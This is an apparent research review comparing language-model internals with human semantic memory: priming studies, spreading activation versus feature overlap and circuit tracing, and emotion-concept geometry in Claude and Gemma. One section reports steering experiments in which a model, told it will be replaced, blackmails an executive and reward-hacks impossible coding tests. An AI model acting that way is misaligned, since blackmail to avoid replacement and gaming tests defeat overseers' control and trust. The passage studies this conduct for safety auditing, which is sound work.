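Researchers normally have to enter the attributes by hand, but Meghdadi and colleagues replaced them with the cosine between the embeddings of the prime and target. To model the fan effect, they subtracted the prime's average cosine with its 20 nearest neighbours, so a prime in a crowded region passes on less activation. This resembles Krumhansl's proposal that crowding affects perceived similarity, and both get asymmetric results from a symmetric measure.

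The published formula multiplies the difference between the cosine and the fan penalty by *S*, but the published predictions don't fit it. "Ash" and "ashtray" have a cosine of 0.39 and a penalty of 0.38. With *S* at 4, the formula gives an activation of only 0.04, which would hardly change the predicted time, yet the published prediction falls by 87 ms. That drop and those for the other listed examples fit a version that multiplies only the cosine by *S*, which gives 4 × 0.39 − 0.38 = 1.18 for this pair. The fan penalty actually tested therefore seems much milder than the formula implies.

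They compared the predictions with human reaction times for 6,631 pairs of words from the Semantic Priming Project, in which the target began 200 ms after the prime. These are the results with Word2Vec embeddings:

| Predictors | Rank correlation | Variation in ranks explained |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the target | 0.30 | 9% |
| Frequency of the target | 0.42 | 18% |
| Length and frequency | 0.48 | 23% |
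| Similarity | 0.20 | 4% |
| Length, frequency and similarity | 0.50 | 25% |
| The same, with the fan effect | 0.51 | 26% |
| Regression on length, frequency and similarity | 0.51 | 26% |

Most of the success comes from the length and frequency of the target, which have nothing to do with priming. Similarity adds about 2 percentage points, and the fan effect adds about 1 more. That last improvement is statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), but an ordinary regression did just as well without the fan effect. The regression had an advantage, though, because its weights were fitted to these data, while ACT-R took most of its constants from earlier work. The result is weak evidence for the fan effect.

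Embeddings from BERT gave almost the same results as Word2Vec's simpler word embeddings. BERT did best at its first layer, and the newer models the researchers tried, including Gemma 2B, did no better.

Meghdadi and colleagues don't give a noise ceiling. The ceiling of 0.41 to 0.57 that follows from the project's reliability applies to priming, the difference between two reaction times. It doesn't apply to the correlations in the table, which are with the reaction times themselves. Those are more reliable because some words are consistently harder than others. The researchers could measure priming properly by predicting how much faster people recognise each target after its related prime than after its unrelated one. Length and frequency would then cancel out, and the known ceiling would apply.

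### Priming in a model's own predictions

Researchers can also look for priming in the model itself. A language model has no reaction time in the human sense, but it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is:

$$\mathrm{surprisal}(w)=-\log_2 p(w\mid\text{context})$$

A word's surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so it is 2 bits for a probability of 1/4 and 6 bits for 1/64. People tend to read words with a higher surprisal more slowly, so surprisal is a reasonable substitute for reaction time. The priming effect is the target's surprisal after an unrelated prime minus its surprisal after a related one. If "butter" has a probability of 2 per cent when the context contains "bread" and 0.25 per cent when it contains "chair", the effect is log₂(2/0.25), or 3 bits.

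Misra, Ettinger and Rayz tested BERT for semantic priming in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020). BERT fills in missing words, so they placed a prime in the context and measured the probability of the target in the gap. Related primes made the target more likely when the rest of the context gave little information about the missing word. The effect shrank as the context became more informative, and in the most informative contexts a related prime could make the target less likely.

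People find a word that makes no sense in a sentence easier to process if it is related to the word they expected or to the earlier context. In *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, Michaelov and Bergen (2022) tested eight language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J, for the same effect, using sentences from three human experiments. The models almost always assigned a higher probability to the related word than to the unrelated one, even though neither fitted the sentence.

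These models are now very old, so the findings may not apply to current ones. Much of the evidence on newer models comes from prompted answers rather than probabilities, partly because companies don't usually release the full probabilities for closed models. Anyone could repeat both tests on a recent open model, where the full probabilities are available.

Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation*, compared GPT-3 with people, using word pairs from human priming experiments. Pairs similar in meaning, such as lime–lemon, produced more activation in GPT-3 than pairs such as sour–lemon. Similarity of meaning also mattered more for GPT-3 than for people, which is one sign that models and people respond to different kinds of relation. The stronger effect of similar pairs in GPT-3 fits the synonyms that Vintar and Javoršek found, and is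 the opposite of what we would expect if the model had learned only which words appear side by side. But similar words also appear in similar contexts, so indirect co-occurrence could still explain it.

None of the other priming studies here separates association from shared category. A direct test would use pairs with only one of the two relations, such as king–crown and fish–lion, and measure surprisal after each prime. In Lucas's meta-analysis, people showed about twice as much priming for associated pairs as for pairs from the same category. A similar ratio in a model would be better evidence of human-like priming than an overall effect.

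The researchers would have to choose the contexts carefully. After "The king wore a", a model should predict "crown" simply because the word fits the sentence. A plain list of words would be closer to the human experiment, but lists usually contain things of one kind, so another animal is likely after "lion, tiger". The researchers would therefore have to test several formats and check that the ratio stayed roughly the same.

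### Why this isn't evidence about features

Similarity to people in a model's prompted words, dense embeddings or SAE features doesn't guarantee similarity in the other two. Kinney argues that the graphs Gemini writes are already stored in its weights and that the prompt only makes them explicit. This is possible, but a model could also work out that an abdomen contains a stomach when asked, even if it doesn't represent the two concepts close together anywhere.

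The mathematics of the final step shows why output can't settle the matter. To predict the next word, a model takes its last activation vector **h** and scores each word *w* by the inner product **u**<sub>w</sub> · **h**, where **u**<sub>w</sub> is a vector for that word. Now transform every activation by an invertible matrix *M*, and adjust the word vectors to compensate. The scores don't change:

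$$(M^{-\top}\mathbf{u}_w)\cdot(M\mathbf{h})=\mathbf{u}_w\cdot\mathbf{h}$$

Transforming a model's activations can change the angles between feature directions without changing its outputs, provided the later weights undo the transformation. For example, two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. A transformation that turns the second into (1, 1) and leaves the first alone raises the cosine to 0.71. The two versions of the model would show identical word associations and priming, even though their feature neighbourhoods were quite different. Training may favour some arrangements over others, but we can't tell from the model's answers which one it has.

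Dense embeddings are closer to features because they measure the model's internal state. But an embedding combines many features, and two words can have similar embeddings because they activate the same feature rather than neighbouring ones. Song and colleagues point out that the embeddings of large language models also tend to cluster in a narrow range of directions, which distorts their cosine similarities. The ACT-R results depend even less on anything like an SAE feature, since the best of them used Word2Vec.

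Much of the data needed to compare feature geometry with word associations in a single model already exists. The LLM World of Words includes associations from Llama 3.1 8B, and researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on this model. A study could match cue words to SAE features and test whether cosine similarities between the features' decoder vectors predict Llama's own associations. It would need to control for how often the words occur together in text and use an SAE trained on the same version of Llama that produced the associations.

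The associations of Mistral and Haiku would provide a useful comparison. All three models learned from similar text, so Llama's features should partly predict the other models' answers. If the features predicted Llama's answers clearly better, their neighbourhoods would probably be related to how Llama produces its associations. If the features predicted all three models' answers equally well, shared patterns in the training text would be enough to explain the result.

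## Does activation spread from a feature to its neighbours?

In Collins and Loftus's theory, reading "bread" partly activates the concept of butter because the two concepts are linked. Three mechanisms in a transformer could resemble this. Feature directions in the same layer overlap, so increasing one feature's activation changes the measured activation of others. Features in earlier layers activate features in later ones through learned weights. Attention, which moves information between tokens, can carry a feature's effects from one word to another. Only overlap follows directly from decoder directions being close, and it is the least like spreading activation.

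### Overlap within a layer

The simplest way to measure how far feature *j* is present in an activation vector **x** is the inner product **d**ⱼ · **x**, called its linear reading. Suppose a researcher adds the direction of feature *i*, multiplied by *a*. The new reading is

$$\mathbf{d}_j\cdot(\mathbf{x}+a\,\mathbf{d}_i)=\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}+a\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$$

so it changes by *a* times the inner product of the two directions. If both have length 1, this is *a* times their cosine. With a cosine of 0.2, a push of 1 along feature *i* moves the reading for *j* by 0.2.

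An SAE calculates a feature's strength from its encoder vector **w**ⱼ instead, so the change is *a*(**w**ⱼ · **d**ᵢ). This change can be zero or negative even when the decoder directions are close, because a separate encoder can learn not to respond to a neighbour's direction. Many SAEs also set a feature's strength to zero unless its reading passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the push adds 0.2, a feature with a reading of 0.1 rises to 0.3 and stays off, while one with a reading of 0.4 rises to 0.6 and its strength jumps from 0 to 0.6.

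This looks a little like priming, in which a partly active concept needs less extra activation to be recognised. However, the threshold is part of the SAE, not the model. A change too small to switch on the SAE feature can still affect later layers because it remains in the activation vector.

Overlap also can't carry activation from one neighbour to the next. Suppose the directions for lion and stripes are perpendicular and tiger lies halfway between them. Adding 1 unit along lion raises the reading for tiger by 0.71 but doesn't change the reading for stripes, because each reading depends only on that feature's own overlap with lion. Overlap alone therefore can't produce the mediated priming seen in people. McNamara and Altarriba (1988) found such priming even in lexical decisions, in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*.

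### Learned links between layers

Each token has a running activation vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Later layers can respond to whatever earlier ones have added. To trace these responses, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it learns to imitate the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Each of its features has an encoder vector at one layer and a decoder vector for that layer and every later one. The direct link from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* in a later layer has the weight

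$$V_{st}=\Big(\sum_{\ell}\mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot\mathbf{w}_t$$

where the sum covers the layers from the source up to the one before the target. This is the inner-product rule again, with the target's encoder vector in place of its decoder direction. A Dallas feature could therefore strongly activate a Texas feature even if their decoder directions were perpendicular. All it takes is that the Texas feature's encoder vector lines up with what the Dallas feature adds.

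Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They grouped related features by hand and found that the Dallas group activated a Texas group, while a group for "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas group and these features together promoted "Austin". The model also used a shortcut that skipped the Texas step.

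The researchers then suppressed the Dallas features. This weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The change of answer is the best evidence here, because the experiment holds earlier layers fixed in a way that guarantees some of the changes in other features. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues did a more systematic check, comparing the influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the links, with the effect of removing the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the calculated links are a good but imperfect guide.

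The Dallas example partly resembles spreading activation. Dallas leads to Austin by way of Texas, and a feature's inputs add up until they pass a threshold. In *Interaction of Dual Primes in Lexical Decision*, Sungaila used Collins and Loftus's theory to derive a similar hypothesis, that activation from several concepts adds up, and tested it by showing people two primes at once.

But learned links can also be negative. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features for basketball raised the score of "basketball" and lowered that of "football" in a small 18-layer model. The two words compete to be the next word, so evidence for one should lower the score of the other. Simple spreading activation would instead predict that basketball features raise the score of "football", because the two sports share a category.

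### Strong links that do nothing

Because millions of features share one residual stream, nearly all of them are linked to one another, including features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest links of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many led to features with no clear connection to games. The list made more sense once they weighted each link by how often and how strongly the two features were active together.

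In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found that the strongest direct link from the token "IN" in a one-layer transformer promoted the ending "utions". That ending never follows "IN" in the training data, so the link could only make predictions worse. They then estimated how much each link affected the model's output and removed the 70 per cent with the least effect. The model's average prediction error rose by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.3. Removing the smallest 70 per cent of links instead raised the error much more.

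So even a direct measurement of the link between two features doesn't show whether the model uses that link. The cosine between their decoder directions is even weaker evidence of use, because it doesn't measure the link.

One example in *Circuit Tracing* comes closer to activation passing between related concepts. Ameisen and colleagues analysed the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with a cross-layer transcoder and also with separate transcoders for each layer. With the separate transcoders, a series of Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, which started a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. Each feature in the chain belonged to a later layer than the one before, so nothing flowed backwards. The cross-layer transcoder had merged these repeated steps, so its results didn't show the chain. The links researchers see therefore depend on the tool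 they use, as do the neighbourhoods.

### Modules of co-activating features

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of features that work together, without using closeness to find them. They ran short prompts through Gemma 2 2B and kept the five strongest SAE features on each token at each layer. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their strengths correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, and dropped features active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text. Each remaining connected set was a module.

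Some modules corresponded to a concept, such as China, and others to a relation, such as "capital city". In some cases the researchers combined several. They then set the features of one module to zero and raised those of another. For instance, they replaced China with Nigeria in a question about China's language, and the model's top answer became "English". These are the proportions of attempts that produced the intended answer:

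| Module replaced | Country facts | Translation | Changes to verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

On country facts, using only the most influential feature from each module worked 83, 83 and 75 per cent of the time. Using the whole module worked more often, but a single feature accounted for most of the success. Removing country modules left accuracy on other questions at 93 per cent or higher, so those modules were fairly specific. The verb modules were less specific, since removing them cut accuracy on country facts from 100 to 73 per cent.

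These experiments show that the modules affect the model's answers, but not that one member activates another, because the researchers changed all the members together. The correlations can't show this either, because two features that are active on the token "China" and nowhere else in the prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent and whether or not one influences the other. A module may often be a single concept that the residual stream carries from layer to layer, rather than activation spreading from one concept to another.

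A better test would increase the activation of one feature in a module and measure the activations of the others. Comparing cosine similarities within and between modules would also be useful if the layers are close enough for their directions to be comparable.

### One feature, many effects

Turning up two features may have different effects even if the features lie close together. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, where they found that removing a given feature rarely has a consistent effect. They applied their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, to three types of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features.

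For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. They ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, with and without the feature, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, which gave one vector of changes per context. If the feature has a stable effect, these vectors should point in roughly the same direction.

They studied two groups. "Value-like" features help determine which country the model assigns to a city. "Pointer-like" features are active on nearly every example of a task that depends on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. (The second group includes a mixed case, translation, and counts a feature again for each task in which it recurs.) The table combines all three SAE types and leaves out value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts:

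| Pattern of effects | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| Other low-dimensional pattern | 2,032 | 3 |
| Opposite directions, or several distinct ones | 26 | 0 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern fitted | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Only about 0.2 per cent of the value-like features had one consistent direction of effect. Pointer-like features could hardly have one, because copying "apple" and copying "car" require different outputs. Still, when the researchers removed nine pointer-like features from the TopK SAE, accuracy on a labelling task fell from 100 to 18 per cent, whereas removing similarly active sets of features left it at about 94 per cent. The exact counts depend on the researchers' thresholds, and the features came from a few artificial tasks, so the figures may not hold for features in general.

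Removing a feature always changes the activation along the same decoder direction. The differences arise in the later layers, whose response depends on everything else in the context. For a small push *a*, the effect on the output is roughly

$$\Delta_i^{(c)}\approx a\,J_c\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where *J*<sub>c</sub> is a matrix describing how the later layers respond in context *c*. Suppose two features have the directions (0.975, 0.224) and (0.975, −0.224), with a cosine of 0.90. In one context, the later layers shrink the first coordinate to a tenth and keep the second. The two effects then have a cosine of −0.68, so they mostly oppose each other. In a context where the layers shrink the second coordinate instead, the cosine is over 0.99. A decoder cosine can't settle how similar two features' effects are, because it leaves out *J*<sub>c</sub>.

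Similarity between decoder directions may still be a useful guide to features' effects on average. For instance, the two determiner features that Zhang and Wang examined had similar decoder directions and very similar effects. Some features also reliably affect particular words. Liu and Deng removed features whose decoder directions favour a coherent set of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Removing one of these features changed the score of its top token more than removing another feature of matched size did in at least 88 per cent of comparisons at every layer tested. But they tested each feature only on the prompt where it was most active, so the effect may differ on other prompts.

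### Attention between words

Overlap and MLPs act within a single token's activation vector. For "bread" to affect the model's processing of a later word, attention has to carry the information there. At each token, an attention head calculates a query vector, and it calculates a key vector for that token and every earlier one. The inner product of query and key determines how much information the head copies from each position. Liu and Deng calculate what a feature contributes to both. If feature *i* is active at the later token with strength *a*, and feature *j* at the earlier one with strength *b*, then leaving out normalisation and a constant, they add

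$$a\,b\,(\mathbf{d}_i W_Q)\cdot(\mathbf{d}_j W_K)$$

to the score, where *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub> are learned matrices. Two features can have perpendicular decoder directions and still produce a high score. Swapping them usually gives a different score, because the two matrices differ.

Circuit tracing takes the attention weights as given, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model moved it there.

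The target's position matters for priming. If "butter" comes immediately after "bread", the model predicts it from the activations at "bread", so a direct link between features at that token could be enough. If other words come between them, attention must carry at least part of the prime's influence. Comparing the two cases would help separate these mechanisms.

### How far the analogy with spreading activation goes

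| | Collins and Loftus | Overlap | Links between layers | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Weakens with distance and fades with time | None of its own | Learned weights can weaken or amplify it | Depends on attention weights, not on elapsed time |
| Direction | Either way along a link | The same both ways for linear readings | From earlier to later layers | From earlier to later tokens |
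| Fan-out | More links leave less activation for each | No division among neighbours | No automatic division | Tokens share a fixed total weight |
| Time course | Fractions of a second | Immediate | A fixed series of layers | Whenever a later token draws on an earlier one |

The analogy fails most clearly on fan-out. Anderson (1983) explains the fan effect by proposing that a concept's activation is divided among the paths leading from it. A push along a feature direction isn't divided among the feature's neighbours. A push of one unit moves the reading of every neighbour at a cosine of 0.2 by 0.2, whether there is one such neighbour or a hundred.

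If a feature's neighbours are perpendicular to each other, the squares of their cosines with the feature can't add up to more than 1, so at most 25 of them can have a cosine of 0.2. This limit doesn't apply to neighbours that overlap with one another, as related features often do.

The same difference shows up in the mathematics of circuit tracing. To include indirect routes, Ameisen and colleagues add up paths of every length:

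$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

This is almost the formula for a random walk through human association norms. Here *A* contains the absolute sizes of the links on one prompt. The feature version needs no factor to make longer paths count for less, because every path runs forward through the model and ends. More importantly, the researchers scale the links *into* each feature to add up to 1, whereas association norms scale the links *out* of each cue. A word with many associates therefore gives less to each, which doesn't happen for a feature with many targets.

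Attention has a closer equivalent of fan-out, since the weights a head gives to tokens add up to 1. If ten tokens match a query equally well and no others match, each gets a tenth of the weight. *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes the standard human experiment, in which participants learn pairs of people and places and recall them more slowly and less accurately when a person or place appears in several facts. Researchers could put such facts in a prompt and measure the probability the model gives to the right place. If that probability fell when a person or place appeared in more facts, the result would resemble the human fan effect, but it would concern competition among tokens in the prompt, not a concept's links in long-term memory.

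The time course of spreading activation is hard to compare between people and language models. In people, activation builds up and fades over fractions of a second, and a strong link speeds up a response. A standard transformer uses the same number of layers for each token whether the link is strong or weak. A strong link can make the answer more probable or make it appear in an earlier layer, but neither effect is a difference in reaction time.

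None of these experiments tests whether a feature activates its neighbours more than other features. Researchers who turned up one feature to test this would need two controls. They would have to subtract the change that carries over from overlap in the original layer, and compare close and distant features that are active together with the first one equally often. If the close features still changed more, a feature's neighbourhood would help predict where activation spreads. Otherwise, the neighbourhood would only show which features are related.

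## Are emotion concepts arranged as in human ratings?

Emotions make a good test because psychologists have a well-studied map of how people rate them, with two main dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how calm or excited it is. Joy is pleasant and excited, serenity is pleasant and calm, and terror is unpleasant and excited. In 1957, Charles Osgood and colleagues found similar dimensions in people's judgements of words in general. James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published ratings of emotion words in 1977, and in 1980 Russell arranged emotions in a circle around the two axes. Researchers can therefore check where a model places each emotion, as well as which emotions are neighbours.

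### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for this layout in an Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. If **x̄**ₑ is the average for emotion *e*, the emotion's vector is

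$$\mathbf{v}_e=\bar{\mathbf{x}}_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_k\bar{\mathbf{x}}_k$$

Finally, they removed the directions that varied most in a set of emotionless dialogues.

The researchers chose the 171 concepts themselves and made one vector for each, so the results are evidence about dense activations rather than SAE features.

Subtracting the average also changes the angles between emotion vectors. With only two emotions, it would make their vectors exactly opposite, whatever the activations were. With 171, it makes positive and negative inner products roughly cancel out. The negative cosines that Sofroniew and colleagues found between emotions such as joy and sadness therefore mean that the two are farther apart than most pairs, not that the model represents them as opposite ends of a line. SAE features for opposites in Gemma, which don't involve this subtraction, had an average cosine close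 to that of random pairs.

The researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters. Most make intuitive sense, such as a cluster of 25 emotions related to anger and another of 20 related to joy. Others seem to group emotions by situation more than by feeling. Proud, triumphant and valiant are in the same cluster as greedy, spiteful and vengeful, perhaps because they all suit a story about winning or getting even. Nostalgic and infatuated are in a cluster with despair and shame.

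Principal component analysis identified the main axes of variation among the emotion vectors. The first component accounted for 26 per cent of the variation and the second for 15 per cent. Human ratings were available for only 45 of the 171 emotions. For these, position on the first component correlated at 0.81 with rated valence, and position on the second at 0.66 with rated arousal. With so few emotions, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and 0.45 to 0.80 for arousal.

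Claude's answers matched human ratings better than its internal layout did. When the researchers had Claude rate the emotion words directly, its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.92 for valence and 0.90 for arousal. But this comparison somewhat understates how well the layout matches, because principal component analysis doesn't use the human ratings, and a direction fitted to them would correlate more strongly.

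### Links between an emotion and a reaction

Sofroniew and colleagues also made vectors from dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly assigned emotion. Emotions were arranged in much the same way within the current speaker's set of vectors and the other speaker's set. But the two sets were nearly perpendicular to each other, so the vector for the current speaker's anger was not a neighbour of the vector for the other speaker's anger.

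The vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" were those for the current speaker being sorry, guilty or docile, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.36. When the other speaker was nervous, the closest were those for the current speaker being impatient, grumpy or irritated. These links are associative, since guilt is a common response to someone's anger but is not similar to anger. However, Claude wrote the dialogues, and it may have written more convincingly when the two assigned emotions suited each other.

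### Do neighbouring emotions have similar effects?

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activations, which is called steering. In one scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test and never blackmailed the executive.

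Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5 per cent of the typical length of an activation vector, raised the rate to 72 per cent. Subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66 per cent. Adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate" reduced it to zero.

Steering had similar effects in coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or reward hack, meaning pass the tests with a trick that defeats their purpose. The rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 per cent with the strongest steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent with the strongest steering towards it. In one steered example, the model cheated with no sign of desperation in its text.

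The layout is a poor guide to these effects. "Desperate" and "sad" are in the same cluster, but adding "sad" made blackmail less common, as did adding "happy". Their cluster has 32 members, so the two may not be especially close, but a researcher who used clusters to find risks could still easily draw the wrong conclusion about "sad". Adding "angry" increased blackmail at low strength, but at high strength the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat.

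Valence was a better guide to the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities, then steered it with 35 emotion vectors while it read some of the descriptions. Steering with "blissful" made activities more attractive to the model, and steering with "hostile" made them less so. Across all 171 emotions, the more pleasant the emotion, the more positively its vector's activation on a description tended to correlate with preference for that activity.

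### The same layout in Gemma

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, before the training that turns it into an assistant. In October 2026 the same researcher extended it to six Gemma 2 models in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*. Both studies used newly generated Claude stories on the original topics. "Tuned" models have had further training to follow instructions:

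| Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal | Nearest ten in the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 0.76 | 0.36 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0.78 | 0.55 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, tuned | 0.77 | 0.58 | 7.6 |

The valence result holds in all six models, and all the Gemma correlations are within the confidence interval for Claude. The arousal result is less dependable. In the untuned 2B model, the arousal correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.66 if the vectors come from the next layer. When Hollowell recalculated the components from only the 45 rated emotions, arousal moved from the second component to the third in every model.

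The families in the last column are clusters of the same vectors, so an emotion's neighbours will nearly always tend to share its family. The column therefore doesn't measure whether the categories are human-like. The emotions do form groups, since random neighbours would share a family only about 14 per cent of the time if families were the same sizes as Claude's clusters. Comparing these groups with human categories would require families sorted by people.

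The first study also found that the cosines between emotion vectors predicted how strongly pairs of vectors were active together on ordinary text, with a correlation of 0.91. This is less impressive than it sounds because Hollowell measured a vector's activity by how far the model's activations pointed along it, so similar vectors would seem active together simply because they overlap. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' measured activities would equal their cosine.

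### Emotion spaces built from SAE features

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, used SAE features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. For each of 26 emotions, they took words that people associate with it and kept up to ten whose active features were most similar to those of the emotion's name. Each language's "emotion space" consisted of all the features active on these words. In Gemma, the English space had 8,249 features and the Chinese one 7,947, each about half of the SAE's 16,000, so many of these features probably have little to do with emotion.

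They then compressed the features' activity on thousands of words into three dimensions, each of which correlated with both valence and arousal. But the compression method used the emotion labels as a guide, which would tend to group pleasant emotions together anyway. A better test used the features to predict people's ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features found in both languages' spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the full set, and much better than features found in neither. Predictions were more accurate for valence than for arousal, and more accurate within a language than across languages.

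This is good evidence that SAE features carry information about valence, but it isn't evidence about feature neighbourhoods, and neither are Guo and colleagues' predictions of brain activity. Wu and colleagues did use decoder directions for steering. Their vector for fear, for example, combined 45 features, and adding it made the model's sentences more fearful according to a separate classifier. They could test the geometry by comparing the cosines between their steering vectors with human ratings.

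### A curve in the layout

In newer work, psychologists often map emotions as a V instead of a circle. Strongly pleasant and unpleasant emotions tend to be high in arousal, and neutral states lie at the bottom. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a similar V in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

They used Reddit comments that people had written and labelled, so their evidence doesn't depend on stories written by Claude. They recorded each model's activations while it classified the comments by emotion, then measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a simple classifier could tell their activations apart. For the 17 emotions with human ratings, the layout matched the valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. However, they kept only the comments that the model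 had labelled correctly, about 19 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Mistral, and these may be the most clear-cut examples.

Choi and Weber tested for curvature by measuring the distance between emotions in short steps through neighbouring emotions instead of in a straight line. This partly straightened the V. They concluded that the layout is modestly curved but that straight axes describe it well, so cosines and principal components shouldn't be badly misleading here.

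Their results also show that the two-dimensional pattern can be faint. The participation ratio measures how many dimensions share the variation, and equals *k* if *k* dimensions share it equally. Gemma's was about 17, and 20 emotions can differ along at most 19 dimensions. The emotions were therefore almost equally far apart, and valence and arousal changed the distances only slightly. This is probably partly because of the distance measure, since a classifier that can separate nearly every pair gives nearly every pair the same distance. Hollowell found ratios of only 7 to 8 with averaged vectors for 171 emotions.

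The choice of examples also affects how emotion concepts are arranged. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, made vectors for six emotions from several sets of stories and images in three models that process both. Two models given the same examples produced very similar layouts, with a median agreement of 0.95. When one model was given different examples, its layouts were less similar, with an agreement of 0.66. Disgust was closer to happiness in layouts from one set of face photographs, but closer to anger in those from most other sources. Much of the close match among the Gemma models may therefore come from the use of the same stories.

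### How demanding is the comparison?

A very crude representation could reach a correlation of 0.81 with valence. If a model sorted emotions only into pleasant and unpleasant, and human ratings were spread evenly along the scale, the correlation would be √3/2, or about 0.87.

Much of this information is also available from word embeddings alone. Hollowell repeated the analysis using only Gemma's input embeddings and found correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 with valence, but only 0.12 to 0.18 with arousal. Earlier studies had also found valence, but not arousal, among the main components of simple word embeddings. Valence therefore fits the common-cause explanation well, because a model could learn it from which words appear together. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embedding model might produce a similar layout. Arousal depends more on what the model's layers compute, so it would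 be the more interesting match if it were as stable as valence.

Valence and arousal leave out much of what people know about emotions. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, yet people don't confuse them. A harder test would be to collect human similarity judgements for many of the 14,535 possible pairs of the 171 emotions, remove what valence and arousal predict, and check whether the vectors explain the remaining variation better than word embeddings do.

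Even a perfect match wouldn't show that a model has feelings. The ratings record what people think emotion words mean, and a calm person can rate "terrified" correctly. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors respond to the emotions of Claude, the user and fictional characters, and saw no sign of a lasting emotional state belonging to Claude. The steering experiments show that the vectors influence what the model does. But adding the "desperate" vector might lead to blackmail just because the model writes what a desperate character would do, whether or not it feels anything.

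## Can neighbourhoods reveal unknown safety-relevant features?

Sofroniew and colleagues could test whether the "desperate" vector leads to blackmail because they had already put "desperate" on their list of emotions. Auditors looking for dangerous behaviour in a model may not know what to list. If related features lie close together, auditors could start from a feature they already know, such as one for deception, and search nearby for others tied to conduct or content that matters for safety.

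### The search, with a worked case

The search would have five steps:

1. Choose a known feature as the seed, such as one that is active on descriptions of lying.
2. List the features whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to the seed's.
3. Extend the list with a random walk. Link each feature to its nearest neighbours, or to the features it most often co-activates with, and score every feature by how often walks from the seed reach it.
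4. Read the passages on which each new feature is most active, and discard the irrelevant features.
5. Turn each remaining feature up and down, and check whether the model's conduct changes.

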